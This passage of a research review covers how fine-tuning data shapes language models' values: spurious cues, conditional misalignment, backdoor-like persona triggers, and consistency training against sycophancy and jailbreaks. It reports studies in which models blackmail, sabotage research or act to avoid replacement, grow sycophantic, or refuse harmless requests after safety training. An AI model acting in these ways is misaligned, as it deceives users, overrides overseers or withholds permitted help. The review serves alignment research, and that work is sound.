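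Cues can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in roleplay. Given that prompt and the unusual answer format of the 90 examples, the model nearly always said its name was Hitler. Some copies also said this when the system prompt told them *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A tester who didn't know the training data probably wouldn't try that instruction.

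### Preference training

Most of these faults began in supervised fine-tuning, but preference training does not clearly avoid them. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning with two preference methods on Llama 3 models. They planted an irrelevant pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples, such as a date in the correct answers but not in the rejected ones. The preference methods did better at math, and supervised fine-tuning did better on most of the questions about a document, with accuracy of about 0.40 to 0.48 compared with 0.30 to 0.34. No method was best overall, and more contamination did not always lower accuracy. The preference methods already led in math at 10% contamination, so part of their advantage may not come from resisting cues.

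Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain why more preference data may not help. In a simplified model, direct preference optimization learns a reward whose difference between the preferred and the rejected response is

$$\beta\left(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\right)$$

Here Δφ_c is the difference in features that determine the preference, such as accuracy, and Δφ_s is the difference in incidental features, such as length. The weights θ̃ measure how far training has moved the model's reliance on each, and β is a scaling constant. Training puts weight on length if preferred responses are longer on average, or if longer responses tend to be more accurate. Both conditions depend on the data source, so more comparisons from the same source would not remove them.

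Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an incidental feature, with the winner chosen at random. If the feature is length, ties show the model cases where length varies but quality doesn't, much as a true invention separates correcting from contradicting. The proof applies only to the simplified model, but ties also reduced reliance on incidental features in their experiments with language models.

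These problems are hard to remove from real preference data. According to Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, training on the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to train the Olmo models improves general performance but makes models less robust to certain harmful requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes attempts to stop Llama 3.1 8B from learning cue-dependent behaviors from the same dataset, such as sycophancy when asked about physics. The attempts reduced these behaviors on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable for only one behavior, inventing links to sensitive resources.

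### When the responses are uniform

A defender of the recipe can fairly reply that none of these datasets had uniform responses. Tülu 3's training data has code for some prompts and prose for others, and Dubiński and colleagues deliberately mixed sabotage with harmless chat. When responses differ like this, a model can lower its training loss by using cues to predict which behavior comes next, but cues don't help it predict a trait that every response shares. A figure like 22.3% therefore can't be carried over to a dataset in which every answer is candid.

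However, the reply works better for uniform manner than for uniform values, because a single value often calls for different behavior. A harmless assistant, for example, answers some chemistry questions and refuses others. The model has to learn the difference from examples, and it can learn an incidental cue instead of the real reason. Tülu 3's 250 rejections all served accuracy, yet they taught the model to deny true facts. LIMA's 13 refusals could mislead a model in the same way if they shared some feature of wording.

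A feature of the prompt may become a cue even if it predicts nothing during training. The original insecure-code dataset contained only insecure code, so nothing in a prompt could predict which responses would be insecure. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the resulting GPT-4o model was misaligned in 20% of its answers to ordinary questions but 65% when the prompt evoked coding. They suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's overall tendencies and ties some of the new behavior to its context. In the earlier formula for traits, 20 points belong to the general level τ and the additional 45 to the response to the situation, s(X). Coding was constant in that dataset, as the chat format is in a dataset of chats.

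Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless data in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 helpful answers to ordinary instructions, leaving out anything related to safety, so every response complied. In one version of the data every instruction asked for a list, in another every one asked for a poem, and a third kept the original mix of styles. All three made the model comply with more harmful requests. The increase was largest when the style of the request matched the training data, so a model trained on poems was especially likely to grant a harmful request for a poem.

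Training on mixed styles did the least damage overall. A simple reading of the invariance view would predict the opposite, because compliance learned across many styles should spread to all of them. The result may be partly because the team had removed lists and poems from the mixture. In a larger experiment with 10,000 poem requests, the share of harmful poem requests that succeeded rose by 39 percentage points. Refusals, like compliance, carried over best within the style in which the model had learned them. Adding ordinary safety examples limited the rise to 17 points, while adding 50 safety examples written as poem requests eliminated it.

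*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports the experiment closest to the recipe. It used about 10,000 varied instructions, with responses all intended to show the same two traits, such as being poetic and skeptical. In some versions, every prompt began with the same irrelevant sentence. That sentence couldn't help predict the traits, but models trained with it showed some of them weakly or not at all when a neutral instruction replaced it. When the sentence was simply removed, both traits disappeared. This loss of traits was greater with larger datasets. These models behaved more like f_chat than f_always, because their traits depended on the fixed sentence much as f_chat depends on the chat format.

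In another version, the fixed opening asked for one of the two traits, and again neither trait appeared without it. Replacing the opening with thousands of rewordings restored most of the trait that the opening hadn't asked for. For uniform data, then, the main risk comes from features that never change, such as a standard system prompt, rather than from the topics and phrasings that a developer has varied.

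The size of that risk is hard to predict. In a different setup, where the responses were math solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters, a fixed irrelevant system prompt made both traits more common in ordinary chat. The experiments used relatively weak models and only one training run per condition. They also tested mostly stylistic traits. A value such as honesty could depend less on a fixed sentence than a habit of writing in French does, because the model may already have that value to some degree.

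## Whether uniform responses teach values or only wording

If every prompt shares a feature, a model may learn to show a trait only when that feature is present. Uniform responses create a different ambiguity. If all the responses are polite and honest, the model could learn to care mainly about politeness or about honesty, and a developer may value one far more than the other.

### Two rules that fit the same responses

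"Be polite" and "be honest" fit the four miniature examples equally well. To see where the two rules part, imagine a user who shares a plan for a bakery whose rent would exceed its sales. There are four kinds of response:

| Response | Polite | Honest | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for sharing this. The bakery would lose money, because the rent is higher than the sales." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
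| "Thank you for sharing this. What a lovely plan!" | Yes | No | No |
| "This loses money. Your rent is higher than your sales." | No | Yes | No |
| "Terrible plan. Nobody buys bread." | No | No | No |

A well-trained model will be both polite and honest whenever it can. If a user says that any criticism would be an insult, the model may have to choose between politeness and honesty. No training example shows how to make that choice, however varied the prompts are.

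A simple calculation shows what happens to that choice during training. Let P be 1 for a polite response and 0 for any other, and let H do the same for honesty. The model has a weight a for politeness and a weight b for honesty, which set the probability of each kind of response:

$$p(P,H) \propto e^{\,aP+bH}$$

A polite falsehood is then e^(a−b) times as likely as a blunt truth. Training on responses that are both polite and honest increases

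$$\log p(1,1) = \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} + \log\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}$$

The two weights appear in identical terms, so training raises both, and whichever was larger at the start stays larger. Suppose the politeness weight a is 2 and the honesty weight b is 1 before training. A polite falsehood is then 2.7 times as likely as a blunt truth. When training has raised the probability of a polite and honest response from 64% to 96%, the ratio has fallen to 1.1. Further training brings it closer to 1 but never below, so the blunt truth never becomes the more likely of the two. If training changes tone more easily than substance, the ratio can rise. The outcome depends on the model's prior, which consists of its preferences before training and which feature it learns faster.

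If the developer makes half of the responses blunt but keeps all of them honest, politeness no longer helps to predict a response, so a falls to 0 while b keeps growing. The blunt truth then becomes much more likely than the polite falsehood. A smaller share would also work. If 5% of the responses are blunt, a levels off at about 2.9 and b eventually passes it. The developer has to spread the blunt responses across topics, because if all of them were about code, politeness and honesty would still go together everywhere else.

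### A value tied to a shallow preference

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) ties values to superficial features in this way and then separates them. Each prompt describes 5, 20 or 40 choices that one user made between two AI tools. In one case, the user always prefers a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and always works the same way. The model then predicts the user's next choice, but with the superficial features swapped, so that the harm-avoiding tool never adapts and the error-correcting tool does. A model that predicts the harm-avoiding tool is going by the value rather than the superficial preference.

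The benchmark covers 11 values, such as justice and tradition, and 20 superficial features, such as formal or casual forms of address. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all now obsolete, chose based on the value rather than the feature in only 30% of cases on average. All nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Giving the models 40 examples instead of five did not improve their scores, as expected when no example separates the value from the feature.

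Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in three of five pairs. Explicitly telling models to go by the deeper value raised the average only to 33%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 25%, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. Results also varied by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42%.

These models' prior usually favored the surface. But the benchmark tests learning from examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The models were also predicting another person's choices, not making their own. A user who has picked the adaptive tool 40 times may actually want a tool that adapts, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that going by the value isn't always reasonable. When they told people which value a user preferred, the participants predicted the user's choice 91% of the time.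 This shows the options were clear, but it doesn't measure how well people do the models' task, because the participants didn't have to infer the value.

### Right actions with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues ran the most relevant training experiments. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it acted as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases.

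The team first generated about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios, kept only those in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses under a system prompt that asked the assistant to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed this prompt before training. The assistant again behaved well in every transcript, but it discussed its ethics and values more often. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%.

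| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, right actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, right actions with ethical reasoning | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one, an assistant that inspects fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system, but most of its answer is about the rival's safety record and the assistant's own tasks. In the other, written under the special system prompt, an assistant could alter performance data. It explains that this would be falsification, admits that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels.

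A right action by itself fits many rules, including "stick to the assigned task" and "avoid unusual actions". An explanation fits fewer, because a model that only sticks to its task has no reason to explain what is wrong with falsifying data. Explanations can therefore distinguish between rules that lead to the same action, much as blunt but honest responses distinguish honesty from politeness. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the special system prompt also called for transparency and deference to humans and may have changed the tone of the responses.

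#### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset was Anthropic's collection of advice on users' ethical dilemmas, whose responses Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution. It contained no scenarios like those in the tests. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defenses to take bigger actions without human approval. The assistant takes the pressure on the architect seriously but declines to name a threshold. It suggests automating small, reversible actions and keeping human approval for anything that could cut off power.

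Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. Training on the scenarios had a narrower effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on them, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

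The quality of the responses mattered more than that of the prompts. Before the final rewrite, Claude had revised each prompt and drafted a response while being encouraged to follow the constitution. Skipping the prompt revision raised misalignment to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The drafts presumably had similar politeness and layout to the final versions, so a shared style seems to have contributed little.

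The tests recorded what the model did with its tools, so a change of wording can't explain the improvement. The result is also hard to explain under a strict version of the invariance view, because the advice consisted entirely of chats and the tests did not. The character view explains it well, since someone who gives principled advice about other people's dilemmas is less likely to commit blackmail. But the advice was related to the tests, because the team generated the scenarios after describing to a model the fault they wanted to fix, a willingness to take extreme, self-interested action. They also have no dataset that gives the same reasons in a different manner, which would show how much of the rewrite's effect came from its values.

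### Documents without a response style

If the prior determines the behavior that the responses don't specify, changing the prior should change that behavior. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training base models on synthetic documents before teaching the models to chat. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AI systems that behaved well. None had the format of an assistant answering a user, so the models could learn little from them about how such answers should look.

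A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. Many described ordinary but difficult conversations. They narrated how characters reached decisions, handled criticism and set boundaries, because the team wanted to convey motives as well as actions. The researchers aren't sure this psychological detail matters, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

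They also turned documents into chats in which a user asks the assistant about its values and it answers. Models trained on the chats recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more about it. The team suggests that models get used to learning facts from documents during pretraining, but might learn from the chats that the assistant invents answers to such questions.

Even after this training, models didn't fully apply the values in every role they were given. They answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. A model can evidently learn a character's values and still apply them differently depending on whether the prompt uses the character's name.

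### The same demonstrations after different documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that the same responses can teach different values. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about how an assistant should behave. One copy's documents attributed the assistant's tastes in cheese to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. The team then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

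The first copy also preferred affordable items in art, transportation and fashion, none of which appeared in the chats. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed weaker versions of these preferences, so the chats contributed. But the chats can't have determined which value each copy learned, because they were the same for both.

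The team then applied the method to scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an agent learns that it may be replaced and could cause harm to prevent this. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The team then trained the models on single-turn chats that applied these ideas.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
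| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and chats | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen3, training on up to 80,000 chats with written-out reasoning eventually matched the method that used documents, and the rate of misaligned behavior approached zero with both. Enough reasoned responses can therefore replace the documents, at least on this test.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. Models trained on a version with five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful act. Adding reasons for the rules reduced the rate of this in Qwen2.5 from 20% to 2%, while adding a similar amount of text as more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. Both additions also lowered overall misalignment.

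### A few responses that break the tie

The fine-tuning data in the cheese experiment stayed ambiguous throughout. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a few examples resolve such ambiguity. Its models assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the profit motive favored the same crew.

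When the motives later conflicted, the models followed the documents they had read in about nine out of ten cases. The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with assignments that favored the opposite motive and repeated the fine-tuning. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed its documents.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favor the other motive |
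|---|---|---|
| Fair charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The 164 examples had more effect than the 190 million tokens of documents. Similarly, the agent learned to look for the coin after the coin moved in 2% of its levels. In the bakery calculation, a small share of responses that separate politeness from honesty also eventually determines which weight is larger.

A few hundred blunt but honest responses might be enough to make a model put honesty first, and a few hundred polite falsehoods that slipped into the data might do the opposite. These numbers may not apply to honesty, because assigning crews is a narrow task with an invented charter, while models start with many associations about honesty. Baines and colleagues also ran most conditions only once.

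They found a milder version of the effect in the shutdown scenarios. In their reproduction of Li and colleagues' work, replacing 2% of the training responses with misaligned ones raised misalignment in Qwen2.5 from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, it reached 65%, so the documents still gave considerable protection. Qwen3 was less sensitive to the misaligned responses.

The two versions trained on the charter documents recited and endorsed the charter about equally often in chat, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. Asking the models about their values would not have revealed this difference, so in this case their talk about values was a surface style.

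#### Rules that no response demonstrated

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a set of related rules carries over as a whole. The documents included all seven charter clauses that could decide an assignment, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. These examples favored the charter over profit, so the motive was no longer ambiguous.

The models learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, with or without the charter documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the team replaced worked examples of the two clauses in the documents with general descriptions. A model that had adopted the charter as a whole should have done better. However, the clauses are technical tie-breaking rules, and you couldn't infer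 from someone's fairness that the crew with the lower registry rank goes first.

### When a change of manner changes the substance

The bakery calculation assumes that politeness and honesty have separate weights, so that training one leaves the other alone. But changing only the manner of the responses can affect how truthful a model is. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this with varied prompts and a uniform manner in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used 1,617 conversations donated by users, balanced across factual, creative, technical and other requests. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 responses to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their exact meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

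The models became warmer and made more mistakes. On questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. When the user expressed sadness without a false belief, the increase was 11.9 points.

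Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Scores on broad knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell. Shorter answers accounted for only a small part of the effect. The team also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

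On the style view, learning to write in a friendlier style should leave a model's answers about as accurate as before. The character view more easily explains the drop in accuracy. In pretraining text, warm people often soften bad news or avoid contradicting a friend, so warm responses are evidence for a character who does the same. Training can therefore favor a character the developer doesn't want, even though the instructions for the training responses called for accuracy. The change was also selective, since the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

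The experiment doesn't fully exclude a less interesting explanation, that the model learned a little sycophancy directly from the training data. The researchers' definition of a warm style includes validating language, which is already close to agreeing with the user. They compared only a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so some of the others may have softened a correction. Either way, developers of friendly assistants should expect the problem, because real responses are unlikely to separate warmth from agreement any more cleanly than this data did.

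#### Patterns that change only the writing

Some features of style do seem to be separable from values. In June 2026, Google DeepMind described using varied synthetic chats to train Gemini 3 Flash to have a list of positive traits. Many of the training responses opened by validating the user's feelings, and the team worried that this might lead the model to encourage a user's delusions. They removed those responses and trained the model again. The retrained model used such openings in 20% of responses instead of 26%, but it was no less likely to confirm delusions. Both versions did much better on the delusion test than a model without the trait training.

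This doesn't directly contradict the warmth study, because the openings remained common and the responses came from training meant to instill good values. It does suggest that emotional language is less of a problem when the rest of the response shows sound judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a similar remedy, training on responses that disagree warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist might, though they haven't shown that it works.

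Google DeepMind also gave a model a bad habit while trying to teach it a good value. The team wanted the model to learn when to act by itself and when to check with the user, so they wrote examples in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" As with Tülu 3's rejections of false inventions, the data lacked cases in which the same value would justify the opposite response. A developer who checks examples one at a time can easily miss this gap.

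Training a model on one value can also affect others in ways that their names don't suggest. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models on one value at a time and tested them on dilemmas covering 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures based on the models' internal activations reached 0.45. Training on one value may therefore change values that look unrelated to it in a developer's specification, while having little effect on some that look similar.

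## How much and what kind of prompt variety widens transfer

The four miniature examples differ mainly in topic. A developer could vary the topic further by adding a hundred more, the phrasing by rewording the same four requests, the format by asking for some of the answers as tables, and the setting by putting the requests into emails and tool logs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) makes part of this distinction by separating methods that paraphrase a fixed task from methods that write new instructions to cover more tasks. If the invariance view is right, each kind of variety should mostly widen transfer across that same kind of change, so adding topics should do little for transfer to a new setting.

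### More tasks or more examples of each

An early experiment compared the number of tasks with the number of examples of each. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch to rewrite strings of letters. Each example gave a rule, such as "replace *ab* with *xyz*", and a string to apply it to. The team fixed the total at a million examples and changed the number of different rules, I, and the number of strings per rule, S:

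$$I \times S = 10^6$$

The test used 100,000 examples with new rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with thousands of examples per training rule, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules. LIMA also scored higher with varied questions than with "how to" titles, though this is less clear evidence that variety helps.

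The kind of rule mattered as well as the number. Some models were trained only on rules about strings with repeated letters, such as *aaabbbccc*. Others were trained only on repeated patterns or only on mirrored ones. These models could apply new rules of the kind they were trained on but scored zero on less restricted strings. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns didn't help, but combining all three kinds did, given enough rules.

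Varying the strings could also make up for having too few rules. With 500 rules, models trained on strings that always contained the target letters the same number of times scored at most 0.07 on strings where that number varied. Training on five different numbers of occurrences raised the score to 0.62.

The threshold of 400 rules is probably of little relevance to a modern assistant. These models had no pretraining, and when the researchers gave Llama 2 a harder version of the task, more rules helped but they reported no such threshold. The task also differs from the recipe because each rule calls for a different output, so the model has to read the rule. When every response is candid, a model can learn to be candid without paying attention to the request. Varied topics are then needed to keep the model from learning to be candid only on certain topics, and that may take far fewer than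 400 topics.

### Rewording an instruction and changing it

Models may need less variety of phrasing than developers expect. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, and then tested them with paraphrases. Choi measured a model's sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of its score M across the paraphrases I_k:

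$$S(\theta) = \mathrm{Std}_{k}\; M(\theta, I_k)$$

Fine-tuning on a single wording reduced this sensitivity to wording by 54 to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was much less sensitive before fine-tuning and showed no clear change afterward, although its final sensitivity depended on which instruction was used in training. The smaller models therefore became more consistent across wordings they had never seen, even though their training prompts were all phrased the same way. The task was narrow, with only two possible answers, and Choi did not train a comparison model on varied wordings.

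A rewording that also changes the right answer is much harder for a model. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned models to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves up, down, left and right. When the team renamed them, for example by telling the model that 1 means up, a Qwen model's success rate fell from 98% to zero. The model could still solve the puzzles but kept answering with the old names. When the prompt gave the new names but the game accepted only the old ones, its success rate was 93%.

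The team then used four random words as the names in each training example. Success with unfamiliar names rose to between 84% and 92%. Success on the hardest puzzles, which had larger grids and two boxes, fell from 19% to 9%, but combining the varied names with written-out reasoning raised it to 40%. Varying the names had taught the model to handle unfamiliar ones but hadn't improved its planning.

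This result complicates the argument about features common to all prompts, because a model can evidently learn either to ignore a constant feature or to depend on it. The Sokoban model ignored the part of the prompt that never changed, so it kept its old behavior in a situation where that behavior was wrong. In the earlier experiment, models came to depend on a fixed opening sentence and lost their traits without it.

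Fewer studies have tested format directly. It can be a strong cue, since asking for a Python string was enough to bring out misalignment in GPT-4o. Varying the format should weaken such a cue, but it is an open question how far a trait learned in several formats would carry over to others.

### Adding tools that nobody needs

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of varied settings during reinforcement learning, starting from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. The original training environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request from a user, with a short system prompt or none. The team kept the users' messages the same and added definitions of software tools and longer, more varied system prompts. Some described circumstances in which helping with the request would supposedly be acceptable.

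The tools in the new environments were never useful for the task, and the model was always talking to a person, so these environments still looked quite unlike the agentic tests of blackmail and sabotage. Mixing them in nevertheless made the model's scores on those tests improve faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant" where they present the result, but describe it as substantial in their introduction. They give no figures in the text, so the more cautious description seems safer.

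The invariance view explains this well. The original environments were all chats without tools, and listing a few tools was enough to break that pattern. However, tools and system prompts changed together, so either could be responsible. The ethical advice from the previous section also improved behavior in a new setting, though it involved no tools, so varying the setting is not the only way to do this.

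### Consistency training

With ordinary varied prompts, the developer relies on the model to learn that the differences don't matter. Consistency training, the strictest form of the recipe, teaches this directly. The model learns to give a changed prompt the response it gave to the plain one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, write the goal as

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

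where g is a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding the user's opinion to a factual question. They argue that ordinary training can't express this goal because it scores each response separately. Two answers may each look reasonable and still contradict each other.

#### Matching the output

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two versions in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The output version, which earlier researchers had developed to reduce bias, works as follows:

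1. Take a plain prompt x, such as a multiple-choice question, and write a changed version x̃ in which the user says they like one of the wrong answers.
2. Before training, have the model answer the plain prompt, and keep this answer, y.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the same answer to the changed prompt.

The loss is the usual one for supervised fine-tuning, with the changed prompt in place of the plain one:

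$$L_{\text{output}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x},\, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the model's weights before training. Nobody has to write a model answer, and the answers are never out of date.

#### Matching the activations

The activation version trains the model to process the changed prompt as it processed the plain one. Irpan and colleagues first checked whether this could work by overwriting a small model's activations on the changed prompt with those from the plain prompt. The share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49% to 86%. Training then builds this effect into the weights:

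1. Run the original model on the plain prompt and record its activations at every layer.
2. Run the model in training on the changed prompt and record the same activations.
3. Adjust the weights to bring the second set closer to the first.

The loss is the average squared distance between the activations h over layers l and token positions t:

$$L_{\text{activation}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\, \big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

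The team compared only the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end, because matching every position made training go wrong. This loss doesn't use responses.

#### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues trained some models to resist sycophancy and others to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request so that a model will grant it. For jailbreak training, they kept only cases where the original model refused the plain request but granted the jailbreak version.

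| Measure | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Correct answers to the same questions without a suggestion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Grants disguised harmful requests, first test set | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Grants disguised harmful requests, second test set | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful, first test set | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
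| Answers harmless requests that look harmful, second test set | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini had little sycophancy to remove, and the activation version's gain is within the margin of error. Smaller models improved more. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 went from resisting 62% of wrong suggestions to 74% with the output version and 73% with the activation version.

The output version was far more effective against jailbreaks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. This is probably partly because every training response was a refusal, so no example showed the model the difference between ignoring a disguise and refusing any request that looks disguised. Tülu 3 had the same problem when it learned to deny true claims. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would fix the excess refusals.

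Training on the model's own answers also seems to have preserved its abilities. When the sycophancy training instead used answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. A comparison for jailbreaks, using less outdated answers, gave mixed results.

### Learning from the model's own attempts

In the output version, the model studies finished answers that it wrote to plain prompts. It gets no practice with the answers it would actually start writing when a user pushes it toward a mistake. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) address this in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They begin with two copies of a model. The student answers the changed prompt, and the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, rates each token of that answer as if it were responding to the plain prompt. For each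 token, they compute

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where π_θ is the student's probability for the token and π_T is the teacher's. A large value means that the student favored a word that the teacher would have found unlikely without the user's remark. Training pushes these values down, and the student writes new answers at each step.

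Across three models, users' wrong suggestions swayed 15.4% of answers before training, 11.2% after the output version and 8.1% after this method. Sycophancy training with the output version also lowered one model's scores on science, math and instruction-following by 15 to 35 points, while this method kept them within about 7 points of the original. However, this method takes more computation, and it fails if no prompt gets the teacher to behave well.

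Han and colleagues also used the method to train models to volunteer information. The teacher saw a request along with a relevant safety fact, while the student saw only the request. For example, when a parent asked for a snack recipe, the teacher's prompt added that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes. Afterward, models gave more warnings in safety areas the training hadn't covered. The method beat supervised fine-tuning on two of three models and matched it on the third. The student learned a habit of mentioning hazards, which is closer to a disposition than ignoring a stray opinion is.

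### Other parts of the network and other failures

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes the result at each token. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, apply consistency training to each of them:

$$L_{\text{MLP}} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{l,t}\big[\cos(\tilde{h}_{l,t},\, h_{l,t})\big], \qquad L_{\text{attention}} = \mathbb{E}_{l,a,t}\big[\mathrm{JSD}(A_{l,a,t}\,\Vert\,\tilde{A}_{l,a,t})\big]$$

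The MLP loss falls as the MLP's activations on the changed prompt, h̃, get closer in direction to those on the plain prompt, h. The attention loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare how each attention head a distributes its attention over the prompt in the two cases. On average across five models, both versions reduced sycophancy much more than the output version did.

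The output version worked better when the failure developed over a whole response or conversation. In one test, the user rejected the model's answers for 20 turns, and some models began to write as if distressed. The output version nearly eliminated this, while the three versions that match internal states made it worse. The output version also removed much of the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues studied. Here, the change to ignore was the prompt that triggered the bad behavior, and the targets were the model's responses without it. Misalignment fell to near zero with the original trigger and also dropped for paraphrases and indirect hints.

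A list of harmless biographical facts about a notorious figure can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. In another experiment, the team trained models on only 200 examples of this kind, all about Hitler, mixed with ordinary instructions. The output and MLP versions then stopped the model from adopting any of 44 characters, 43 of which were new. But none of the methods worked reliably when the facts came after the question instead of before it. This weaker transfer to a new prompt order suggests that variety of format deserves more attention than it gets.

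Training against one failure also affected others, sometimes for the worse. The table shows results for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

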